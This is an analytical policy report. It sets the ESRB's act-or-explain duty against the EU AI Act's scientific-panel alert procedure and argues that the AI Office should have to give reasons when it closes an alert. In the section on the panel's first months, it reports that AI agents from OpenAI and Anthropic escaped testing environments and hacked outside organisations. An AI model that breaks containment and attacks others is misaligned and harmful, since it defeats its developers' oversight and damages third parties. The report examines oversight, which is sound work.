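The group of senior members who reviewed the ESRB in 2024 also discussed "inaction bias", the temptation for authorities to wait. Limiting mortgage lending annoys borrowers and banks immediately, while the benefit is avoiding a crisis that might never have happened anyway. The group argued that the duty to explain makes waiting less comfortable, and that majority voting prevents a reluctant country from vetoing the advice. Authorities might even act early to avoid receiving a recommendation. Some might welcome one because it helps them overcome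 political resistance at home.

#### Why binding powers were difficult

In 2010, Ferran and Alexander read the case law of the Court of Justice to mean that the EU could not let an agency make general laws, or take decisions that involved political discretion, complex economic assessments or a choice between conflicting public interests. Macroprudential policy involves all of these. For instance, a limit on mortgage lending may protect banks at the expense of people who want to buy a first home.

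They concluded that the ESRB stays just within the limits set by the case law because it can only warn and recommend. Some scholars already considered this reading of the case law outdated. Restricting the ESRB to these powers also avoided a political fight over how much supervisory power to move from member states to the EU.

This argument explains the choice made in 2010, but it is a weaker reason to rule out a different choice now. Since 2014 the ECB has been able to impose higher capital buffers on banks in the banking union than national authorities have set. EU law therefore allows a European institution to overrule national authorities on some macroprudential measures. But this power covers only banks in participating countries, and the ECB, unlike the ESRB, is an institution named in the EU treaties.

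### The case that the duty is too weak

In 2009 the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee discussed whether the ESRB might become a "toothless talking shop" that duplicated the work of others, but it also concluded that it would be a mistake to underestimate the ESRB's potential to have real effects. According to Ferran and Alexander, Sony Kapoor called for the ESRB to have statutory powers in a 2010 report for a European Parliament committee. In the European Parliament, Sylvie Goulard had also suggested that the ESRB might eventually need to go further.

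These critics wrote before the regulation was final. The text that Parliament and the Council adopted supports several of their doubts.

The de Larosière group wanted follow-up to risk warnings to be mandatory, but a government can satisfy the regulation by sending a letter that convincingly explains why it has not acted. It may then receive the same score as a government that followed the recommendation in full. If the ESRB finds the explanation unconvincing, it circulates that finding confidentially, and the Council does not have to act on it.

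Warnings are weaker still, since they require no answer and so are easier to ignore. But they are easier to adopt than recommendations, which should make them the natural choice for an early alarm.

The international comparison also supports the critics in one respect. Ferran and Alexander acknowledged that persuasion has limits, especially with powerful countries that are unlikely to need money from an international institution. Unlike the IMF, the ESRB cannot offer or refuse loans, so a finance minister who can tolerate some criticism has little else to fear from it.

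### Whether the duty changes what authorities do

The most complete figures come from the 2024 review of the ESRB, which covered the 24 recommendations that the ESRB had assessed by then.

| Result | Share of grades |
|---|---|
| Complied | 61% |
| Largely complied | 16% |
| Partially complied | 3% |
| Did not act, but explained this sufficiently | 20% |

The review group found only one case of non-compliance in the ESRB's history, too small a share to appear in the rounded percentages. The case concerned a 2020 recommendation on margin calls, which are demands for more collateral when the value of a financial contract changes. Sudden calls can leave firms short of cash.

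These figures show that addressees take the duty to reply seriously. If they regularly ignored the ESRB or sent it worthless answers, there would be far more failures, assuming the grading was at all honest. The figures are much weaker evidence that the duty made authorities change their policies.

#### What the percentages count

The group treated each grade for each addressee as one observation. Recommendations had between one and 90 addressees, so a request to 90 authorities could count 90 times as much as a request to a single government.

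Suppose nine recommendations each had one addressee, who ignored it, and a tenth had 90 addressees, who all complied. The ESRB would report a compliance rate of 91%, even though nine of its ten recommendations had failed. Nothing suggests the real figures are this misleading, but the method gives little weight to recommendations aimed at one country, where political resistance may be greatest.

Some of the grades cover an entire recommendation and others only one part of it. The group used only the grades in published compliance reports, so the figures exclude authorities' responses to recommendations that remained secret.

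#### Who does the grading

The ESRB grades the responses to its own advice, using assessors from its member institutions, many of which are also addressees. The review group's four members were insiders too. Olli Rehn was joined by Luis de Guindos, the ECB's Vice-President, and by Stephen Cecchetti and Pablo Hernández de Cos, who held senior posts on the two advisory committees. These ties give the assessors and reviewers a good understanding of the ESRB, but also a reason to want it to look effective.

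The 20% of cases in which authorities did nothing are especially hard to interpret. The ESRB accepted the explanation in nearly all of them. The authorities may have had excellent reasons, for instance that their country has no market of the kind that worries the ESRB. But assessors may also have been reluctant to criticise their colleagues. The percentages fit both possibilities, so someone outside the ESRB would have to regrade a sample of the explanations to tell them apart.

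#### The missing comparison

Even perfectly accurate grades would not show what authorities would have done without the recommendation. The ESRB issues recommendations about serious risks, which national authorities often already know about. A fair test would compare similar countries that did and did not receive a recommendation. But the ESRB does not choose its addressees at random, and many recommendations go to every country at once.

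One of the ESRB's greatest successes was its 2011 recommendation that every member state give a national authority responsibility for macroprudential policy. By 2014 all of them had established such an authority or were doing so, and the European Commission called the recommendation's impact "very tangible". But the Commission also noted that new EU banking rules required member states to designate an authority to apply the new capital buffers from January 2014. The ESRB's recommendation came first and probably sped things up, but the change was partly due to binding law.

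Creating an authority does not necessarily give it much power, either. In its *Effect Analysis* (2017), which accompanied the proposal for the later reform, the European Commission found that some of the new authorities could apply macroprudential measures themselves, while others were mainly consultative.

Selection also affects compliance rates. The people who vote on recommendations often lead the authorities that will have to respond, so they are more likely to support requests they find acceptable. A high compliance rate might therefore mean that the ESRB is persuasive, or that it seldom asks for anything its members strongly oppose.

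The results of the housing warnings look worse, since the ESRB found the response inadequate in ten of the 18 countries it had warned. But the housing assessments measured whether policy was adequate for the risk, while the compliance grades measure whether authorities did what the ESRB requested or justified not doing it. The difference in results therefore doesn't show that the duty to explain makes recommendations work better than warnings.

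The numbers could also understate the ESRB's influence. If authorities act early to avoid a recommendation, as the 2024 group believed, their action does not appear in compliance reports. The group did not estimate how often this happens, and the claim remains plausible but untested.

### Whether anyone reacts to a bad answer

Article 17 depends on someone reading the explanations. A government has more reason to explain itself well if other governments or members of Parliament will object to a poor explanation.

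The Council has had few opportunities to show whether it would do this, since the ESRB has found only one addressee non-compliant. That record is compatible with both views of the system. Supporters can argue that the threat of an adverse finding was enough to produce good answers. Critics can reply that the ESRB may avoid harsh findings because it does not expect the Council to back it up.

According to the European Commission, respondents to its 2013 consultation wanted more publicity for the ESRB's recommendations and for what addressees did about them. They also suggested closer and earlier contact with the Economic and Financial Committee, so that member states would understand how their decisions affected financial stability.

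Parliament holds regular hearings with the ESRB's Chair, who is also the President of the ECB. These generally took place immediately before or after its ECB hearings with the same person, and in 2017 the European Commission observed that many of the questions at the ESRB hearings were really about the ECB. Having such a prominent Chair gives the ESRB authority, but it may also draw attention away from the ESRB's own work.

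Parliament sometimes puts political pressure behind the ESRB's advice, as the legislators had hoped. The European Parliament (2026) called on the Commission to reform the rules for money market funds, which investors use much like bank deposits, in line with recommendations from the ESRB and ESMA. But Parliament still had to ask for the reform, which shows how long a recommendation can wait when it depends on new legislation.

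### Whether harder powers would silence the board

Supporters of soft powers fear that the ESRB would issue fewer warnings if the legal consequences were greater. Ferran and Alexander thought this might happen even with its existing powers. Because its advice can trigger legal duties for others, the board might become cautious and bureaucratic. It might also hesitate to publish a warning that could frighten markets, and this caution could become a habit.

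They worried that the ESRB could be too closely tied to formal procedures to have the flexibility of soft law, while still depending on other institutions to enforce anything. If those institutions performed badly or fought over their responsibilities, the ESRB's reputation could suffer as well.

The record supports part of this prediction. The ESRB held back during the European debt crisis and did not publish its first warnings until September 2016. But it kept making recommendations. It had published seven by August 2014 and had issued 30 on its own initiative by the end of 2024, about two a year in both periods.

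Binding powers cannot entirely explain the board's caution, because it has none. Publicity may matter more, since a warning about a fragile banking sector can cause investors to withdraw their money even if no one is legally obliged to respond.

Binding powers would probably add to this caution. False alarms are already harmful because, as the European Commission noted in 2017, too many poorly justified warnings and recommendations would damage the ESRB's credibility. If a false alarm were binding, the addressee would also have to carry out an unnecessary measure. The national central bankers who dominate the board might also be less willing to vote for something that could bind their own country.

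This is a good reason not to make every warning binding, but a weaker objection to strengthening the response in other ways. For example, the Council could be required to discuss adverse findings, or addressees could be required to reply to warnings. Neither change would force an authority to adopt a policy it considered wrong, although either might make board members think harder before they voted.

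### What the official reviews concluded

In its first review, which drew on a public hearing and 137 consultation responses, the European Commission found that every stakeholder was satisfied with the ESRB's advice being non-binding. But some respondents were national authorities, which had little reason to ask for a stronger ESRB because it would have bound them. Most stakeholders also thought it was too early to judge whether the advice had any effect.

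They complained mainly that some recommendations came late, one of them after the problem had already been addressed, and that the formal drafting sometimes put addressees off and made them defensive. The Commission's answer was more soft power, such as published letters and public statements that the ESRB could use before issuing a formal warning or recommendation.

A letter is certainly quicker, and it may start a more useful conversation. But it does not trigger the duty to act or explain.

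#### The 2017 analysis

Three years later, the European Commission judged the ESRB "generally well-functioning" and its shortcomings relatively minor. It was most concerned about who sat on the General Board, how independent the ESRB appeared to be from the ECB, and how the ESRB organised its work. The Commission considered turning the ESRB into an independent authority or placing it inside a dedicated agency, but rejected both ideas as disproportionate. Moving away from the ECB would also have deprived the ESRB of much of its expertise.

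These options concerned the ESRB's structure rather than the strength of its recommendations. Unlike in 2009, the Commission did not compare binding powers with the existing arrangement, so its analysis is weak evidence against them.

Systemic risk should be lower if the reforms worked, but the Commission considered it impossible to isolate their effect. Even the number of warnings and recommendations would be a poor indicator, because a more effective ESRB might issue more of them, or it might resolve more problems through informal contacts and issue fewer.

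#### The 2024 review group

Rehn's group unanimously considered the ESRB's mandate fit for purpose. None of the group's eight recommendations would have given the ESRB binding powers or changed the duty to act or explain. The group wanted better risk assessment, including stress tests of the whole financial system, and more attention to firms outside banking. It suggested that the ESRB's views on individual countries could feed into a separate EU procedure on economic imbalances. It also proposed a report on systemic risk twice a year, a forum for sharing knowledge, a fixed term for the head of the Secretariat and a review of resources.

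The group saw a more urgent weakness in the ESRB's access to data. The ESAs had always met its requests, but slowly. During the market turmoil of March 2020 and the banking problems of March 2023, the ESRB did not have immediate access to the balance sheets of banks and insurers, so it could not analyse how the risks in their assets and liabilities interacted. The group therefore asked for a change in the law that would give the ESRB detailed data from the ESAs immediately and automatically.

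An ESRB with stronger enforcement powers but the same data might not have recognised the danger any sooner.

When the General Board later agreed on its follow-up to the report, it put most emphasis on better risk assessment and a system-wide approach to policy, according to Finadium's *ESRB calls for stablecoin scrutiny, flags NBFI risk analysis*.

#### The review due by the end of 2024

Article 20 of the ESRB regulation required the Commission to report to Parliament and the Council by 31 December 2024 on whether the ESRB's mission or organisation needed to change. The Commission also had to consider alternative models. It is unclear whether the Commission has produced this report.

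The ESRB's own contribution, a report by Rehn's group, came out on 18 December 2024, according to the ESRB's announcement that day. This left the Commission 13 days to take the published version into account. Parliament and the Council amended the regulation in 2025, but their changes dealt mainly with data rather than the strength of recommendations.

#### The proposal to give up some tasks

The ESRB has meanwhile asked for fewer responsibilities. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Simplification of ESRB tasks through legislative amendments* (2025), it published proposals for the Commission on 11 December 2025, in a note dated 31 October. It proposed ending or reducing its involvement in around 30 of the roughly 90 tasks that other EU laws had given it.

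It scored each task from 1 to 4 by its importance for the financial system. A score of 1 means the task concerns local problems that would almost never threaten the system, and a score of 4 means it is central to the ESRB's mandate. Tasks with low scores are candidates for removal, usually by deleting the reference to the ESRB from the relevant law.

The candidates include consultations on the contents of plans for dealing with failing banks, and a never-used power to recommend how national authorities should set certain minimum values in banks' calculations of mortgage losses. But the ESRB would keep its role in guiding national authorities on the countercyclical capital buffer, which banks build up in good times to absorb losses in bad ones.

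The savings would be small. The ESRB expected to free the equivalent of about two full-time staff, plus almost one more through changes to its internal procedures. The proposals would not change its founding regulation, so it would keep its power to issue warnings and recommendations, and addressees would still have to answer them.

However, the ESRB does want a binding rule on one subject, reciprocation. When a country tightens its requirements for bank lending, foreign banks that lend there may escape them unless their home authorities reciprocate by applying the same measure. Reciprocation is voluntary for some measures, and the ESRB encourages it through recommendations, a process it describes as cumbersome. Its General Board has asked for reciprocation of these measures to become mandatory when the amounts involved are large enough. EU legislation would impose the obligation, so the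 ESRB would not need the power to give orders.

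## How experts can raise an alert about an AI model under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, gives independent experts a formal way to raise concerns about an AI model. A scientific panel of up to 60 experts can send the AI Office a qualified alert, which is a reasoned notice about a particular model. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can investigate companies, and the Commission can fine them. But if the Office decides not to act on an alert, the rules do not require it to tell the panel why.

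### General-purpose models and "systemic risk"

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build them into many products. The Act puts the most capable ones in a class "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria include the size of the model and its training dataset, and its number of registered users, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Companies that provide models in this class must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity.

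"Systemic risk" means something different in the AI Act than in the ESRB's work on the financial system. Under the Act, the risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and includes large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A single model can pose such a risk, so an alert is normally about one company's product.

### The two grounds for an alert

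Article 90 allows the panel to send a qualified alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose AI model:

- (a) poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level"; or
- (b) meets the conditions in Article 51 for the systemic-risk class.

The panel needs only a reasonable suspicion to raise an alert. Ground (a) covers any general-purpose model, including those outside the systemic-risk class. However, the risk must be concrete, and the panel must be able to link it to a model. An industry-wide concern, for instance that new models are becoming harder to monitor, would fit poorly, but the panel could raise it in an ordinary opinion.

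Ground (b) helps the AI Office find models it has not yet classified. Providers must notify the Commission when a model crosses the training compute threshold, so the Commission depends heavily on providers' own figures. Several civil society groups criticised this reliance on self-declaration in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). An alert could identify a model whose provider had miscounted its compute, or a smaller model with unexpectedly strong capabilities.

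An alert must include a contact point for the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it has gathered itself, but it does not have to propose a remedy. The rule on the contact point refers to the provider of a model "with systemic risk", although both grounds for an alert can apply to models outside that class. The wording is probably loose drafting, because a strict reading would defeat much of the purpose of the alert.

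#### What an alert allows the Commission to do

Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter after an alert. It can request documents and information from the provider, evaluate the model, and request measures such as restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market. The European Commission's *Recital 163* page reproduces a passage from the Act's preamble that describes alerts as notices that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". This suggests that the legislators expected the Commission to follow up routinely, but a recital cannot turn the "may" in Article 90 into a duty.

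The Commission can use these powers without an alert. But an alert can prompt it to look at a model it would otherwise have missed, or make it harder for the Commission to ignore a model it already knows about.

#### The 2026 amendments

The first amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They do not appear to have changed the alert procedure. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 90* page lists the same grounds for an alert, and uses the same word "may", as the earlier version in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*. The amendments did simplify the fees that member states may have to pay for help from the panel's experts.

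### How the panel adopts an alert

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. Members can start preparing an alert at any time, without a request from the AI Office.

To send the alert, the experts need the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 if the panel has 60. The Commission justified this threshold by pointing to the possible consequences for the provider. Not voting has the same effect as voting against the alert. On a panel of 60, an alert with 30 votes in favour and 10 against would fail by one vote. By contrast, the ESRB's threshold for a confidential warning depends only on the members present.

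The panel's rules of procedure could make this easier or harder. They must cover voting, including by a "silence procedure", in which a text normally passes unless members object before a deadline. If the panel could use this procedure for alerts, members who did not respond would help an alert pass. The implementing regulation does not specify whether silence can count towards the 31.

Preparing an alert also takes time, and the panel's members have other jobs. The Commission pays them for leading a task as rapporteur or contributing to one, but only if the AI Office requested the task. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative would therefore normally be unpaid.

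The experts can collect evidence at a hearing with companies, researchers and other stakeholders. The Chair may ask the secretariat to organise a hearing if at least three members request one. But the Commission must publish the list of participants and the conclusions, so a hearing would suit a general topic better than a confidential suspicion about one company.

### How the panel gets information from companies

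The panel cannot demand information from a company directly. Its rapporteur must ask the AI Office for help, with the backing of at least one-third of the members (20 of 60). The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary.

The AI Office has two weeks to decide and must take trade secrets into account. If it agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission to request the information from the company. Only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, normally two, may then see the information, and only for a limited time. The AI Office can still refuse them access if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality.

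This could complicate the panel's vote on an alert. Perhaps three members would have read the company's documents, and the other 57 would have to rely on whatever those three could tell them without breaching confidentiality. Some members might reasonably hesitate to support an accusation they could not check.

An alert that members start themselves may not have a rapporteur. Under Article 7 of the implementing regulation, the Commission "may" appoint one for each task after consulting the Chair, while Article 15 refers to a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat. The panel cannot make the appointment alone under either article. Without a rapporteur, nobody is entitled to request company information, so the members would have to use other evidence, such as published tests or their own research.

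### What the AI Office must do with an alert

The panel sends its alert through a secure online interface, which also lets it correct or withdraw the alert. The AI Office then decides whether to use its powers. Before using them, it must inform the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. If the Office takes a measure, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission. Otherwise, the Office closes the alert.

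The AI Office has two weeks to process an alert, counted from the day it receives a "complete" alert. At any time before it decides, the AI Office can request more information, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the information arrives. A request on the thirteenth day could therefore delay the decision considerably. The implementing regulation does not limit the number of requests or set any consequence if the AI Office misses the deadline.

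Two weeks is still a demanding deadline for a small office. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). But the AI Office does not have to finish an investigation in that time. Asking the company for documents counts as a measure, so the AI Office can respond to a serious alert by sending a list of questions.

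#### The missing duty to give reasons

The same implementing regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons if it refuses either of two other kinds of request. The panel can ask for company information, and market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products comply with the Act, can ask for the panel's help.

| | Qualified alert | Panel's request for company information | National authority's request for the panel's help |
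|---|---|---|---|
| Support needed on a panel of 60 | 31 members | 20 members | None |
| Time for the AI Office to respond, once complete | Two weeks | Two weeks | Two weeks |
| Reasons if the AI Office refuses or takes no measures | Not required | Required by Article 16 | Required by Article 14 |
| What the AI Board must be told | Any measures | All requests and decisions | Not specified |

An alert needs the most support from the panel's members but gives the panel the weakest right to an answer. The AI Office must explain a refusal if 20 members ask for a company's test results, but if 31 members warn that the company's model is dangerous, it can close the alert without giving a reason. It also does not have to tell the AI Board that it has closed the alert, so national governments might never learn about it.

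The AI Office might have good grounds for saying little publicly, because a full explanation could reveal a company's trade secrets or the Office's plans for an investigation. In some cases, it could still explain its reasons to the panel's members, who have signed declarations of confidentiality, without putting either at risk.

The 2026 amendments make the omission more noticeable. According to the recitals of the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), national authorities can ask the AI Office to act against AI systems that only the Office supervises. Within four months, the Office should either announce that it intends to use its powers or explain why not. This rule does not cover the panel's alerts about models.

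General EU law might partly fill the gap. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the administration to give reasons for its decisions, and the panel's members could argue that this includes a decision to close an alert. That argument would probably fail, because closing an alert doesn't change anyone's legal position.

### Whether an alert would become public

Article 12 of the implementing regulation requires the panel to work transparently. The secretariat must publish the members' names, CVs and declarations of interests, the rules of procedure, and the panel's "opinions or recommendations" on its tasks under Article 68(3) of the AI Act. The article does not list qualified alerts among the items to be published.

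An alert could be considered a kind of opinion. Article 68(3) includes alerting the AI Office among the panel's tasks, and an alert sets out the experts' reasoned view of a model. If so, the secretariat would have to publish it without undue delay, except for anything that would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or the EU's strategic interests.

The opposite reading seems more likely. The implementing regulation uses the term "qualified alert" throughout, and its separate chapter on sending and handling alerts does not mention publication. The secure interface also suggests that the Commission expected alerts to contain sensitive material. Publishing an alert immediately could warn a company before an investigation, or damage its reputation over a suspicion that later turned out to be wrong.

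Even on the broader reading, Article 12 covers only what the panel produces, not what the AI Office decides. A newspaper might be able to report that the panel had raised an alert, but the AI Office would not have to disclose that it had closed the alert.

Members could not easily publicise a rejected alert themselves. They must not disclose confidential information from their work on the panel, and the Commission can dismiss those who do.

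### How much the panel depends on the Commission

The panel sends its alerts to the Commission, which also appoints the panel. The AI Office has no separate legal existence, and references to it in the AI Act count as references to the Commission. The Commission decides how many experts to appoint, up to 60, and selects them after an open call. It also appoints the Chair and Vice-Chair, on the panel's recommendation.

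The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, run the panel's secretariat. The secretariat manages conflicts of interest and monitors whether the panel follows its rules of procedure. The panel adopts those rules by simple majority, but the secretariat must propose and agree to them. The AI Office, which receives the panel's alerts, therefore helps write the rules for issuing them.

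The Commission cannot legally dismiss a member for supporting an unwelcome alert. Under the implementing regulation, it may dismiss experts who resign or who no longer meet the requirements on independence or confidentiality. But members serve for only two years, and the regulation sets no criteria for renewal. A member who wants another term might hesitate to vote for an unwelcome alert, although most members have careers outside the panel and little to lose financially.

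Members serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from anyone. They may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could compromise their independence. These rules leave them freer from outside pressure than the central bankers and supervisors on the ESRB's General Board, who often vote on advice to their own institutions.

At least four-fifths of the panel's members must be nationals of the EU or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and no country may have more than three members. On the membership list published by the European Commission, 49 of the 60 experts are nationals of these countries. The other 11 include Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Miles Brundage from the United States. Most members work in academia, and others work for independent research groups, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The panel nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh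 from Ireland as Chair and Nicolas Moës from Belgium as Vice-Chair.

### The panel's first six months

In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts for a year, starting that August, while it had few formal tools and its main enforcement powers had not yet begun. But applications to join the expert panel stayed open until 14 September 2025, and the Commission did not appoint the experts until 1 June 2026. The panel therefore did not exist for the first ten months of the period when its alerts were supposed to be most useful.

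The AI Office gained its enforcement powers two months after the appointments. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that by late August the Commission had sent more than 30 AI companies information requests about safety, security and how they train their models. This was the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act.

#### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

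In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. Events like these might lead the panel to suspect a concrete risk from a particular model.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology. They discussed incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop more capable AI systems.

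Virkkunen revealed that month that the AI Office had sent requests for information to both companies. The office had found the documents they volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, confirmed that the panel had contributed questions to the Commission's requests since the special meeting. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and how each company had changed its risk assessment and its safety and security practices.

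The panel has therefore influenced an investigation, but the public record shows no qualified alert from it. Neither the Commission's web page on the panel nor its account of the November meeting mentions one, though this is weak evidence because alerts can stay confidential.

Informal cooperation is useful when the AI Office is already interested in a case, because the experts can suggest questions without organising a vote of 31 members and the AI Office gets their help before it writes to the companies. But outsiders cannot tell how many of the experts' questions the AI Office used, and informal cooperation would be less useful if the panel wanted an investigation that the AI Office did not.

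The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November in Brussels, almost six months after the Commission appointed it. The AI Office briefed members on its enforcement work and invited them to propose topics. Members discussed how to begin work on model evaluations, cyber risks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

#### Whether the Act covers models in testing

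In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had sent only information requests and was still assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

Legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies to the two companies' incidents, because the incidents happened during testing. Article 2(8), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

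If the exclusion covers a model in internal testing, the AI Office may be unable to follow up an alert about it, even if the model has already attacked outside organisations. The panel's alert might then have no legal effect until the company releases the model.

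## Which ESRB features an AI alert procedure could copy

Authorities that receive an ESRB recommendation must respond to it, although the ESRB cannot force them to act. The AI Act's scientific panel sends its alerts to the AI Office, which has the power to act but no duty to respond. The EU has at least three options: leave the alert procedure as it is, require the AI Office to act or explain why it has not, or attach automatic consequences to an alert.

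### Three positions

#### Leave the procedure alone

Parliament and the Council gave the ESRB the act-or-explain mechanism because the board had no power to give orders. By contrast, the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and ask its provider to withdraw it from the market, and the Commission can impose fines. On this view, an alert is a tip to an enforcement agency. Such agencies usually choose their own cases and would get less done if they had to justify every decision not to pursue one.

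Informal cooperation also seems to work, since the panel has already contributed to the European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. There is no public record of the AI Office closing an alert, so the case for reform is based on a gap in the rules rather than a known failure.

Two public statements come close to this position, although neither is about alerts. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, told Soares that the AI Office had the necessary legal powers but needed political backing, resources and technical expertise.

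Benifei's point can also support reform. An office with strong powers and few staff may have to leave some alerts uninvestigated, and outsiders could not tell whether it had closed an alert because the model was safe or because nobody had time to look into it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was facing criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

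The AI Office also cannot count on companies to report their own incidents. Soares reported that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to submit a required report about an incident in May. In that incident, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. When a company does not report an incident, an alert may be the only formal notice the AI Office receives.

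#### Require the AI Office to act or explain

Even if the AI Office has enough power, a decision not to use it can leave no public trace and give the experts nothing to respond to. A duty to act or explain would make an alert harder to ignore, though it would not force the AI Office to investigate.

The idea is already familiar in this area of law, since the AI Office must explain its refusals of some other requests.

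The omission for alerts may be an accident. The European Commission's implementing regulation lets the AI Office respond to an alert by asking "the requesting member" of the panel for more information "to substantiate the request", although an alert comes from the whole panel and is not a request. The same phrases appear in the article on requests for company information, where they make sense. The drafters apparently adapted that article for alerts without its paragraph on reasons. But they may have left the paragraph out deliberately, since deciding not to investigate a company is more sensitive than deciding not to ask it for documents.

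The ESRB's record does not show how often a duty to explain changes a decision, which weakens this position. The AI Office might learn to write acceptable refusals and otherwise carry on as before.

#### Attach automatic consequences

An alert could instead trigger a measure automatically. The AI Office might have to send the company questions or evaluate the model. More drastically, the alert could place the model in the systemic-risk class until the Commission decided whether it belonged there.

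The main argument for an automatic measure is speed. An explanation comes only after the AI Office has decided not to act, and by then the harm may have happened. With an automatic measure, an inquiry would also go ahead if the AI Office delayed, because the Office would have to decide to stop it rather than to start it.

It could also protect the AI Office from political pressure. According to Uuk, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen has acknowledged that Washington opposes international AI regulation. The Commission might find it easier to question an American company if EU law required it to.

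Some campaigners want tougher enforcement, but the closest public proposals do not make enforcement automatic after an alert. Uuk reports that The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, in an open letter to EU leaders, asked the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

The objections depend on what an alert triggers. Answering questions takes up a company's time, but temporary classification would impose legal duties based on a suspicion. Most of the experts who voted for the alert might never have seen the company's documents. The company could probably challenge such an alert in court, because the alert would change its legal position. Letting alerts do this might also conflict with the EU case law that helped limit the ESRB to giving advice, since outside experts would in effect be making a discretionary decision.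 Experts might also raise fewer alerts if each one had serious legal effects.

### Which rules would have to change

The AI Office could adopt some of the ESRB's features without a change in the law. For instance, it could voluntarily explain to the panel why it closed an alert.

The panel can add more specific procedures for issuing alerts to its own rules of procedure. It must review those rules at least every two years, so it has regular chances to change them. But it needs the agreement of its secretariat, which the AI Office helps to run.

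Duties for the AI Office belong in the implementing regulation, which the Commission can amend after a committee of member state representatives has given its opinion. This is much quicker than amending the AI Act, which requires Parliament and the Council. However, the Commission would be binding itself, and it could later remove the duties by the same procedure. By contrast, the ESRB's addressees must respond under a regulation that only Parliament and the Council can change.

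An implementing regulation also cannot contradict the AI Act or change its substance. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, so requiring it to use them would probably mean amending the Act.

### Testing the features one by one

#### Written reasons by a deadline

If the AI Office had to give reasons for closing an alert, the panel would learn whether the Office had found the model safe, doubted the evidence, lacked staff or believed it had no legal power to act. The panel could then respond to doubts by gathering more evidence, and could report a staff shortage to the people who set the Office's budget.

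Written reasons would be especially useful when the law is unclear. The Commission told Soares that providers' duties to manage systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, said there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. If the AI Office closed an alert because it doubted its own powers, its written reasons would show that its practice was more cautious than the Commission's public position.

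The extra staff time should be modest, even for an evaluation unit that Stan put at 36 people. Alerts are likely to be rare because each needs a majority of the panel, and the AI Office already has to evaluate them within two weeks. The greater risk is that a company might present a closed alert as proof that its model is safe. The AI Office could reduce this risk by stating that it judged only the evidence available at the time.

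Some reasons would contain company information that only a rapporteur and contributors may read, so the AI Office would need a full version for them and a shorter one for the rest of the panel. The present rules provide for a rapporteur to follow up an alert only if the AI Office takes a measure. If it takes none, it would also need someone to receive the full version.

The two-week deadline would also be much more reliable if the AI Office could ask for more information only once.

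ESRB addressees must also report what they have done. The AI Office can comply with the alert rules by sending a company one letter. A rapporteur and two contributors would then advise on the measure, but the AI Office would not have to tell the other members how the case ended. A second report after, say, three months would show whether the letter had led to anything.

All of this could go into Article 19 of the implementing regulation. The paragraph on reasons could copy Article 16(3), which covers refused requests for information, almost word for word.

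#### A copy to the AI Board or Parliament

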